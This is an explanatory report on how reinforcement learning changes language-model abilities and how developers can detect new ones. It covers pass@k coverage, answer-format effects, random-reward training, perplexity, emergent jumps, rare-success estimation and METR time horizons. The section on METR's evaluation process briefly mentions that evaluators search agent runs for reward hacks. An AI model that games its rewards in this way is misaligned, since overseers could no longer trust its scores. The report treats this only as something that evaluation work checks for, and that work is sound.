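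After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@32 substantially. When the model was fine-tuned before RL, fine-tuning greatly increased pass@32, and RL then reduced it slightly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen worked solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning, so RL refined those solutions instead of finding new ones.

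This can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics runs that Yue and colleagues studied also started from base models without fine-tuning them first, and coverage still fell. The results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found appear only with more attempts. The Qwen models may also have seen many worked solutions during pretraining, which would have much the same effect as fine-tuning.

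RL after fine-tuning can also raise coverage. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, with separate problems for fine-tuning and RL. In one 1-billion-parameter model, RL raised pass@16 on mathematics from 36% to 49%. In another set of runs, they varied the number of epochs over the 100,000 RL problems. Beyond four epochs, pass@16 fell sharply, even as the share of correct answers kept rising.

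That share can improve because the model has stopped solving its hardest problems. Qi and colleagues compute it only over problems with at least one success in 16 attempts. A problem that the model solves once in 16 lowers the share, but if the model stops solving it, the problem drops out of the calculation and the share rises.

Using separate problems fits the explanation by Bansal and colleagues, and the decline after repeated passes resembles the late part of the 450-update run. Together, the experiments suggest that narrowing depends a good deal on what the model has already seen and how often RL repeats its tasks, and that RL doesn't inevitably cause it.

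Pretraining played a large role even in the experiments where RL widened coverage. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, direct RL did less well on MATH than on GSM8K, which is easier. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from RL much more than moving to a 4-billion-parameter model did. Models with higher pass@k before RL also generally had higher pass@k afterwards, so a developer could use coverage before the run as a rough forecast of coverage after it. The forecast may miss some failures, because RL failed to improve some of the earliest checkpoints on some random seeds, and the scores quoted above exclude those runs.

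### Learning the answer format

Part of the apparent improvement in reasoning comes from better answer formatting. In the Indic-language study, nearly all of the rise in the mathematics score coincided with the model boxing its answers more often. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this effect by grading every response twice, once for strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer inside the markers the model learned to use in training, and once for lenient accuracy, which ignores the markers.

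A short GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share of responses with the right markers from 9% to 53%. Lenient accuracy changed much less. Du and colleagues then found that the activity patterns RL had strengthened most mainly tracked arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding those patterns to the base model, without any RL, raised its strict accuracy to 19.2%. Adding random patterns did not have the same effect.

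Du and colleagues restarted training from the point where progress seemed to have stopped and continued for 2,000 steps. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model had also got better at reaching the right answer. By the end, 98% of responses had the right markers and the two accuracies were equal. In their analysis of timing, about 86% of the growth in the strengthened patterns came in the first 50 steps. A sharp gain early in a run is therefore more likely to come from format than a slow gain later on is.

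A gain in lenient accuracy can still come from elicitation. With a related mathematics model, Du and colleagues took the 29 school-level problems that the base model had got wrong and the RL-trained model had got right. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, with a single-attempt success rate of 23.5%. The base model could therefore already solve these problems some of the time before RL, which a single wrong answer to each had hidden.

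Formatting may also account for some of the gap at k = 1 in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues. They gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, to keep conditions the same for base and trained models, and noted that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses. In their own training run, pass@1 on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in 150 updates, while pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. A good prompt might have achieved part of the pass@1 gain without any training.

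Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) hold RL fixed and vary the starting model in *Singularity-Bench*, a benchmark in which AI agents work on building AI systems. In one task, each agent has 12 hours to continue pretraining a small Llama model, and every resulting checkpoint then goes through the same five-hour RL stage. After this stage, the original model averaged 9.5% on tests of mathematics, code and science, while checkpoints from different agents scored between 3.9% and 31.9%.

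Zhou and colleagues conclude that the RL stage mostly taught answer format and that the starting checkpoint largely decided the score. But format also affected how well the starting checkpoints did. The best agent had already trained its model to finish long solutions in the format the grader expected, and three of the worst checkpoints failed mainly because they had not learned to do this. The result is strong evidence about a short RL stage with a low learning rate, but little evidence about a run that lasts for weeks.

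A developer can check for this effect fairly easily by saving the responses and regrading them with a more lenient grader. If the rise in score between two checkpoints disappears, the later model has learned to present its answers in a form the original grader accepts. If the rise remains, the developer still has to find out whether the earlier checkpoint could have found those answers with more attempts.

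### Training with random rewards

If a model improves when its rewards are assigned at random, the improvement can't come from information about which attempts were correct. Several groups have found such gains, but they disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in pretraining. Another is that the clipping rule in GRPO favours whatever the model already tends to do. A third is that random rewards do less damage to more accurate models, because these models make fewer wrong attempts that could be rewarded by chance.

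Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran RL on checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They generated new arithmetic problems for the test, so the model was unlikely to have memorised the answers. On early checkpoints, RL barely helped even with correct rewards. On later ones, correct rewards helped but random rewards did little. Some runs with random rewards improved greatly on checkpoints from after the start of mid-training (the last part of pretraining, which uses carefully chosen data).

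They then trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards. The earlier checkpoint, from just before mid-training, began at 2.5% accuracy, and the later one, from 5 billion tokens later, began at 13.5%. When both were trained on rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint reached 80% in the best of 16 runs, while the earlier one never ended above 9.5%. Since the training material was identical, the difference must come from what the later checkpoint had already learned.

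A further test replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run with random rewards raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Apparently, the prompt had to indicate the kind of task before chance updates could make the useful behaviour more common.

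The best runs make the effect look larger than it usually is. On the rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 points across its 16 runs, against 0.6 for the earlier one. A random reward can push a model towards a useful habit or away from it, and most runs stayed far below 80%. Choosing the best run also requires a graded test, which brings back some of the information about correctness that the random rewards left out.

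Still, a developer who sees scores rise under correct rewards can't assume that the model learned the answers from the reward, because a control run with random rewards might have produced part of that rise. A model's current score may also be a poor predictor of what training can bring out. Two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic test reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

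### Perplexity as a yardstick

If abilities come mainly from pretraining, a developer could track them by measuring how well the base model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this approach in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026. He argues that pretraining creates a model with abilities that are hard to predict, and that prompting, fine-tuning and RL then elicit them. He proposes that developers compare their models by log-perplexity and agree on limits based partly on it.

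Log-perplexity is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on held-out text or code:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

T is the number of tokens in the test. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average (a geometric mean), and 0.69 means about 50%.

Pachocki's figures are for OpenAI's internal codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. He reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it switched to a model that scored about 0.76 and began to get results he calls groundbreaking. He expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not claim to know what they will be.

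Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their results are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses progress outside pretraining. He gives the most important example, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This greatly increases what the model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Finally, nobody knows how low perplexity can go, because some of the text is impossible to predict. He expects small improvements near that floor to correspond to large gains in ability.

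Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the figures but argued that the measure leaves out at least half the picture. He read OpenAI's chart as showing that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, except for the larger GPT-4.5, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

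The two readings are compatible up to a point. Pachocki can say that GPT-4 already had a latent ability to reason at length, and that RL brought it out later. But if every ability that a later method brings out counts as latent, no result could contradict the claim. A fair test would apply the same modern RL recipe to an old and a new base model and compare the results, much as Zhou and colleagues did on a small scale. Neither OpenAI's chart nor its experience with mathematics provides that comparison, because pretraining and post-training both changed from model to model. Mowshowitz similarly asks how much of the link between lower perplexity and better mathematics is due to everything improving over time.

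Log-perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and a model scores 0.80 on it, while another cuts the same passage into 200 longer tokens and a second model scores 1.00. Both models have a total error of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second model's log-perplexity is a quarter higher. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

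Companies can compare their models' results if they share the test. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's test set and tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that developers with different tokenizers report the error per byte of text instead of per token.

Log-perplexity can't be the main measure of progress during an RL run, because a model could learn to reason at length, check its work and finish tasks it used to abandon without predicting a codebase any better. It is more useful before the run, as one indication of how much existing ability RL may be able to bring out.

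### From small models to production runs

Nearly all of the controlled evidence comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on short mathematics problems with a single correct answer. These experiments show that pass@1 can rise while coverage falls, that a change of format can look like better reasoning, and that a model can improve without any information about which answers are correct. Developers of frontier models have to consider each of these as a possible explanation for a rising score, but the experiments can't show how much of a particular frontier gain each one explains.

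The size of the narrowing varies a lot, even among small models. Out of nearly 3,000 questions, one 14-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues tested gained 8 and lost 23, a much smaller net loss than in the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL models. Larger models may hold on to their abilities better, but the 14-billion-parameter model had also solved most of the questions before reinforcement learning, which left few to gain.

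Production runs also have features that these experiments lack. NVIDIA trained on 21 environments at once, which may reduce the repetition that seems to go with lost coverage. NVIDIA also distilled Nemotron 3 Ultra from teacher models after the main RL stage. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from a stronger one beat its base model at every k they tested, so a production pipeline might add abilities through distillation even if its RL stage did not. They also give the lack of multi-turn interaction, in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again, as a possible reason RL found nothing new in their experiments.

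For short tasks, a developer can test its own checkpoints. Making 64 attempts at each of 100 tasks with two checkpoints takes 12,800 rollouts, about as many as the Nemotron 3 Super run used in three updates. Counting the tasks that only the older checkpoint can solve, and those that only the newer one can, would show lost abilities that an average score hides. Lenient grading and a good prompt for the older checkpoint would remove much of the effect of format.

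This approach works less well on long tasks, where adding an ability is harder to distinguish from bringing one out. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the others, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. Training may only have made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, yet the model can now complete a task that the earlier checkpoint would not have completed in any realistic number of attempts.

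## Detecting abilities that appear suddenly

A developer who tests a long task only for completion may see no successes for weeks and then a steep rise. The model may have made steady progress that the score didn't capture, learned the ability quickly within a few dozen updates, or had the ability for some time before anyone ran a test that required it. The developer can easily check the last possibility by running the test on old checkpoints. If a test written in week six gives 60% on the current checkpoint and 58% on the one from week three, the ability is at least three weeks old. Distinguishing steady progress from fast learning requires a finer score, more frequent tests, or both.

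### Steady progress that looks like a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the model can't recover from a mistake. The table shows four checkpoints, and the error rate per step falls by half or slightly more from each one to the next.

| Reliability per step | Whole task completed | Average steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
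| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |
| 98% | 67% | 16.3 |

The number of steps rises by about four each time, while the completion rate starts near zero and then gains 11, 24 and 31 points. On a test with only 20 such tasks, the first checkpoint would most likely complete none.

The argument that many apparent jumps come from the metric goes back to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They were responding to reports of "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. If an answer needs L correct tokens in a row, then roughly

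accuracy ≈ (probability that one token is correct)^L

so accuracy can shoot up while the error per token falls smoothly. They tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on long answers jumped with model size, but when they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was gradual. Adding test problems also showed that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the task, scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

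A pass mark can also make steady improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reported pass rate as the probability that an underlying score exceeds a threshold. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points and the pass mark is 70, raising the average from 60 to 70 to 80 takes the pass rate from 2% to 50% to 98%.

Some jumps in ability still appear when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked checkpoints through pretraining on two multiple-choice knowledge tests. Three metrics (accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve markedly only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers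 and compared runs that differed only in their random seed. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous error score. An average over seeds can therefore look smooth even though almost no run was near the average.

Critics have also questioned the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total gain by the typical step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, gives the example of four models with accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. This example scores 8.5, too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump.

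The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A continuous score can show when progress begins, possibly at a definite point, without implying that the whole ability arrives at once. The jump can also matter even when the metric creates it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about is often all-or-nothing. A model that gets 19 of 20 steps of a cyberattack right may do little damage, but a slightly better one may do a great deal. A finer score is useful to the developer mainly because it can give earlier warning.

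### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

These studies compare models of different sizes or checkpoints from pretraining. In RL with pass/fail rewards, gains can also be sudden because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. As the model improves, more groups contain a success it can learn from. With eight attempts per group, the chance of at least one success is 0.8% when the model's success rate is 0.1%, 7.7% when it is 1%, and 57% when it is 10%.

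A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each update includes 100 groups of eight attempts at similar tasks, and every group with a success raises the success rate on those tasks by 1% of its current value. Going from 0.1% to 1% then takes about 114 updates, and going from 1% to 10% takes about 12. An ordinary reward chart would show a long flat line and then a sharp rise, even though the success rate grew tenfold in both periods.

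*RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun and colleagues, shows this kind of curve. They built DELTA, a set of synthetic programming problems sorted into families, to follow one skill at a time. In one family, the model writes a program in an invented language to sort robots by the sequence of colours on a tape. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, and RL with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. This helped for about 100 updates, but progress stalled while almost no programs were fully correct. They then switched back to the pass/fail reward. The rate of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then climbed quickly to nearly 100%.

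They call this "grokking", the term for when models memorise their training data and only much later begin to generalise. Here the training reward itself stayed flat, so the resemblance is loose. Some of the sharpness may also come from the metric, which required a program to pass every test case. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale would help show how much it had already grown during the flat stretch.

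Sun and colleagues also made the jump happen earlier by including up to three past successes on a problem in later groups for that problem, although the model then took longer to converge. Showing the model the test cases it had failed and letting it continue also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable. Earlier practice on some other puzzles could replace the partial-credit stage. The model mastered the target family after practice on matching colour patterns, but stayed stuck after practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers. A change to one part of a production run's task mix could therefore cause a rapid gain in another.

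A plateau can also end without help. In a second experiment, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with a pass/fail reward throughout. Its success rate stayed near zero until about update 200, then jumped to around 70%. One possible explanation, from theoretical work covered in the survey by Hu and colleagues, is that RL at first reinforces moderately good choices that the model already makes often, and the best choice stays rare until the model samples it after long exploration.

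Some plateaus do not end in a jump. On a harder family of the robot puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

### Partial credit as an early warning

A developer can look for progress before the first complete success by dividing a task into milestones and recording how far each attempt gets. If few attempts reach the later milestones, testers can set up the state that the model would have reached and start the model from there.

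Milestones can show that a model scored low for a reason other than lacking the ability under test. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) examined AI agents on long security tasks. On one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing what it obtained in earlier steps. The milestones showed that it had mostly failed to obtain anything to reuse, so its final score was weak evidence about that ability. A later checkpoint that improved only at the opening steps could therefore appear to have suddenly learned to reuse what it obtained.

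Partial credit has a mixed record of predicting sudden gains in ability. In the DELTA experiments, it rose and then stalled both on the problem family that the model eventually mastered and on the one it never solved. Occasional complete solutions distinguished the two families better, because the model had begun to produce them only on the family it later mastered. Partial credit can also reward approaches that can't lead to a full solution, such as a program that handles the easy test cases with a method that can't be extended to the hard ones.

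Developers can also easily read too much into a record of failures at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a record implies about a model that gets many tries. Suppose a task has four milestones and the model fails ten tests at each. At 97.5% confidence, that record is still compatible with a success rate of about 9% at every milestone, or about 1 in 17,000 for all four in a row. Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, the developer can conclude that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start, but only within 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

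Both figures assume that the model does no better after reaching a milestone by itself than when it starts from the state the testers prepared. The tests don't check this assumption, and it could easily be wrong, because a model that has worked its way to a milestone may have notes, files or an understanding of the system that a model starting from the prepared state lacks.

### Many attempts and rare successes

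A developer can also look for complete successes while they are still rare. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n. After 100 failures in a row, the true rate could still be about 3%. In the simple model of RL above, a task with a 3% success rate would reach 10% within a few updates.

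How the attempts are spread over tasks also matters. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task its own success probability for a particular agent, and the benchmark score is the average of these. A model that can solve only ten of 100 tasks, each a quarter of the time, would fail all 100 about 6% of the time if it tried each task once. Repeated attempts at each task can reveal a small group of tasks on which the model is starting to succeed. Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the tasks that strong models can't solve, because an average over a large mixed test hides changes in performance on them.

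Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sample each task until the model has succeeded r times, usually once or twice, and estimate its success rate as

rate = r / K

where K is the number of attempts it took. They stop at a large limit, such as 100,000. With this method, they found small models with success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would have recorded as zero. The rates rose steadily with model size. By fitting a curve to a series of models that started at 30 million parameters, they predicted the score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model on a code-writing test to within 0.05%.

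Stopping at the first success makes the estimate too high on average. For a true rate of 1 in 1,000, r/K with r = 1 averages nearly 7 in 1,000, because early lucky successes give very high estimates. Waiting for at least two successes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias as long as sampling never hits the limit. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where correct guesses far outnumber the successes that come from a weak ability. In a test on naming films from emoji, Hu, Liu and colleagues had to leave out films whose titles are common words, since the model could produce those by chance.

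On some tasks, the rates grew faster and faster with model size, and the usual curve couldn't fit them. The need to get several steps right doesn't explain this, because if each step follows the usual curve, the whole task either follows it too or slows down relative to it. A finer measurement can therefore turn an apparent jump into a smooth curve and still show that progress is speeding up.

When successes are very rare, sampling from a second model can reduce the number of samples needed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to harmful responses. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces such responses more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If 20% of the altered model's responses are harmful and the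 original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. They estimated rates of this size from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful responses. Overall, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

To apply this to RL, a developer could sample solutions from a later checkpoint and calculate how likely the earlier one was to write them. The weights would probably vary enormously for solutions thousands of tokens long, making the estimate unreliable. The estimate would also miss solutions that only the earlier checkpoint tends to find.

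A rare success may also depend on the prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each of several hundred prompts produces a given behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities (after taking logarithms twice) and extend it to a much larger set of prompts. 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value when they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000. In a broader set of tests on the single most effective prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method applies to one fixed model, so it can indicate that a checkpoint already has an ability that ordinary testing missed, but it can't predict that the next checkpoint will gain one.

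### Fine-tuning an early checkpoint

Snell and colleagues tried to predict an ability before the model showed any sign of it. They observed that when they fine-tuned checkpoints on a task, the models began to succeed at it earlier in pretraining, and that more fine-tuning data brought the starting point further forward. Their procedure takes several checkpoints that score no better than chance, fine-tunes each on different amounts of data, and fits the results with

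performance = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score without the ability, and A is how steeply the score rises. E(D) is the loss at which progress begins after fine-tuning on D examples. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts when the model will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. That margin is not tiny, since the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own codebase differ by only 0.08, though on a different scale. On two benchmarks, the method gave useful warning when the models still needed about four times as much training compute. On the other two, it did so only when they needed about twice as much. On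 GSM8K, it also failed at one point between two successful predictions.

All of these checkpoints came from pretraining. Pretraining loss would be a poor measure of progress during RL, so a developer would have to replace it with something like RL compute and test the method again. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to work less well for agents that must combine many skills, and they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up learning or brings out an ability the model already has. In either case, if fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is enough for the week-three checkpoint to do something dangerous, the developer has reason to test later checkpoints more closely, even if the ordinary score is zero.

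### How often to test

The right interval between tests depends on how fast an ability could grow and how many attempts the developer can run. In the simple model above, testing every 100 updates could miss the whole rise from 1% to 10%.

Frequent small tests use the same budget well. With six attempts after every update, the chance of seeing at least one success before the rate reaches 1% is about 82%. With 300 attempts every 50 updates, which is the same number overall, the chance ranges from about 60% to 98%, depending on when the tests fall. The small tests are more predictable and can detect a new ability sooner, provided that someone adds up the results across checkpoints. But they give little information about any one checkpoint, and loading and setting up each one adds overhead. A sensible compromise is to run small tests throughout and a large one after any success or any change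 to the task mix, the reward or the token limit.

More testing produces more false alarms, in which noise is flagged as a rise in ability. A developer who compares 50 checkpoints on 20 abilities makes 1,000 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a run where nothing changes will produce about 50. Repeating every flagged test with fresh attempts and a 1% limit on that chance would cut this to about one false alarm in every two runs. Using a much stricter limit from the start would also work, but real gains would be detected later.

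Fresh attempts don't help if the grader is wrong. A grader that accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 will produce about ten false successes in 10,000 attempts, enough to look like a rare ability. Evaluators should read the first successes to check for this. If they are genuine, evaluators can test whether the ability is as broad as the overall score suggests by scoring the responses with a different metric, varying the prompt and looking at each type of task separately.

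### Abilities without a test

None of these methods detects an ability that nobody has written a test for. In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki says the company may not currently be testing for the next major abilities. A standing set of unsolved tasks, like OpenAI's open problems in mathematics, can help but covers only the kinds of task that someone thought to include.

New abilities can also come from combining skills that the developer tests separately. In the bouncing-ball experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model on one complication at a time, such as a moving container or added gravity. Afterwards, it solved 60–70% of several kinds of problem that combined two complications, which it had almost never solved before RL. It still solved almost none of the special cases that needed a new idea, such as trajectories that repeat perfectly. Testing combinations would catch some abilities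 that separate tests miss, but twenty skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a developer can check only a sample at each checkpoint, preferably a different one each time.

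## Measuring performance on long tasks

Long tasks test many skills together, and nobody has to list the combinations in advance. An agent that spends hours debugging a large program has to plan, use tools, remember what it has tried and recover from its mistakes. A score on such work can show abilities that short tests miss, but training may have produced a newer checkpoint before the score is ready.

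Evaluators also have to decide what counts as long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses "long-horizon" only for tasks whose outcome depends on the agent retaining information, keeping dependent steps consistent or recovering over repeated interactions. Token or action counts don't identify these tasks. Runs of Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens even though each decision is simple. Repeated failures can also turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one, so a longer attempt may come from a weaker model. The time a skilled person needs is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the model.

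### Cost and delay

A developer with more hardware can run many attempts in parallel, but the actions within each attempt must still run in sequence because each depends on the result of the previous one. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research-engineering tasks, allows up to eight hours per attempt.

Much of the delay comes from setting up the runs, restarting them and checking the results. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its evaluators first set up access to the model and choose a harness, using a small set of development tasks. They then launch six runs of every task in a larger test set, or about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but faults in the infrastructure or the tasks often force restarts. Afterwards the evaluators check whether the model had enough tokens,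 use language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacks, and have several people review the suspicious runs. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

A test of the week-three checkpoint might therefore finish in week five. At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a developer would produce 34 to 67 checkpoints in one to two weeks. The result would still help the developer judge whether its quicker tests were reliable, but it would come too late to guide decisions about safeguards for the weeks in between. A developer that tests its own checkpoints in a fixed harness can skip much of the set-up after the first round, but someone still has to read the suspicious runs.

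Long tasks are also scarce, partly because people have to complete them first. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's method, used more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, for a suite of 170 tasks. On the two parts of the suite with the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. At that rate, getting three successful timings of a 16-hour task would take about six attempts, or more than 90 hours of skilled work if failed attempts last as long as successful ones.

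### The time-horizon method

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, where length is the time the task takes skilled humans. To find it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of four and nine hours give a length of six hours. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

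The agent then attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. With logarithms to base 2, the log-odds of success rise by β each time t halves.

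A checkpoint with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. Going from 50% to 80% success means raising the log-odds by ln 4, or about 1.39, which takes 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of task length. This fivefold gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be just over two minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

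The next table shows the success rates the formula predicts for this checkpoint and for a later one whose horizon has doubled.

| Human time for the task | Horizon of 8 hours | Horizon of 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 35% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 35% |

Doubling a model's time horizon raises its success rate at any one task length by only 6 to 15 percentage points, so a test with a few dozen attempts could easily miss the improvement.

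The curve also hides a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same tasks therefore does little to make the horizon more accurate, and a suite whose tasks happen to be easy for their length will overstate the horizon.

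That error affects every model tested on the suite, so Kwa and colleagues trust the trend across models more than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, reaches a similar conclusion about the human timings. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Similarly, the ratio between the horizons of two checkpoints tested on the same tasks should be more reliable than either horizon. This helps a developer steer a training run, but it is less useful for applying a safety threshold set in hours.

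Even the ratio needs careful interpretation, because METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model improving at a constant pace would appear to speed up while its horizon was between 2 and 30 minutes and slow down afterwards.

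### Mythos Preview and the limits of the suite

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The 228 tasks fall into only about 80 families of similar tasks (METR, 2026).

The next month's frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already close to the limit. After correcting a modelling mistake in March, METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. Cotra explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the times humans need for the long ones are more often guesses. *Why it's getting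 harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee points out that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper bound with.

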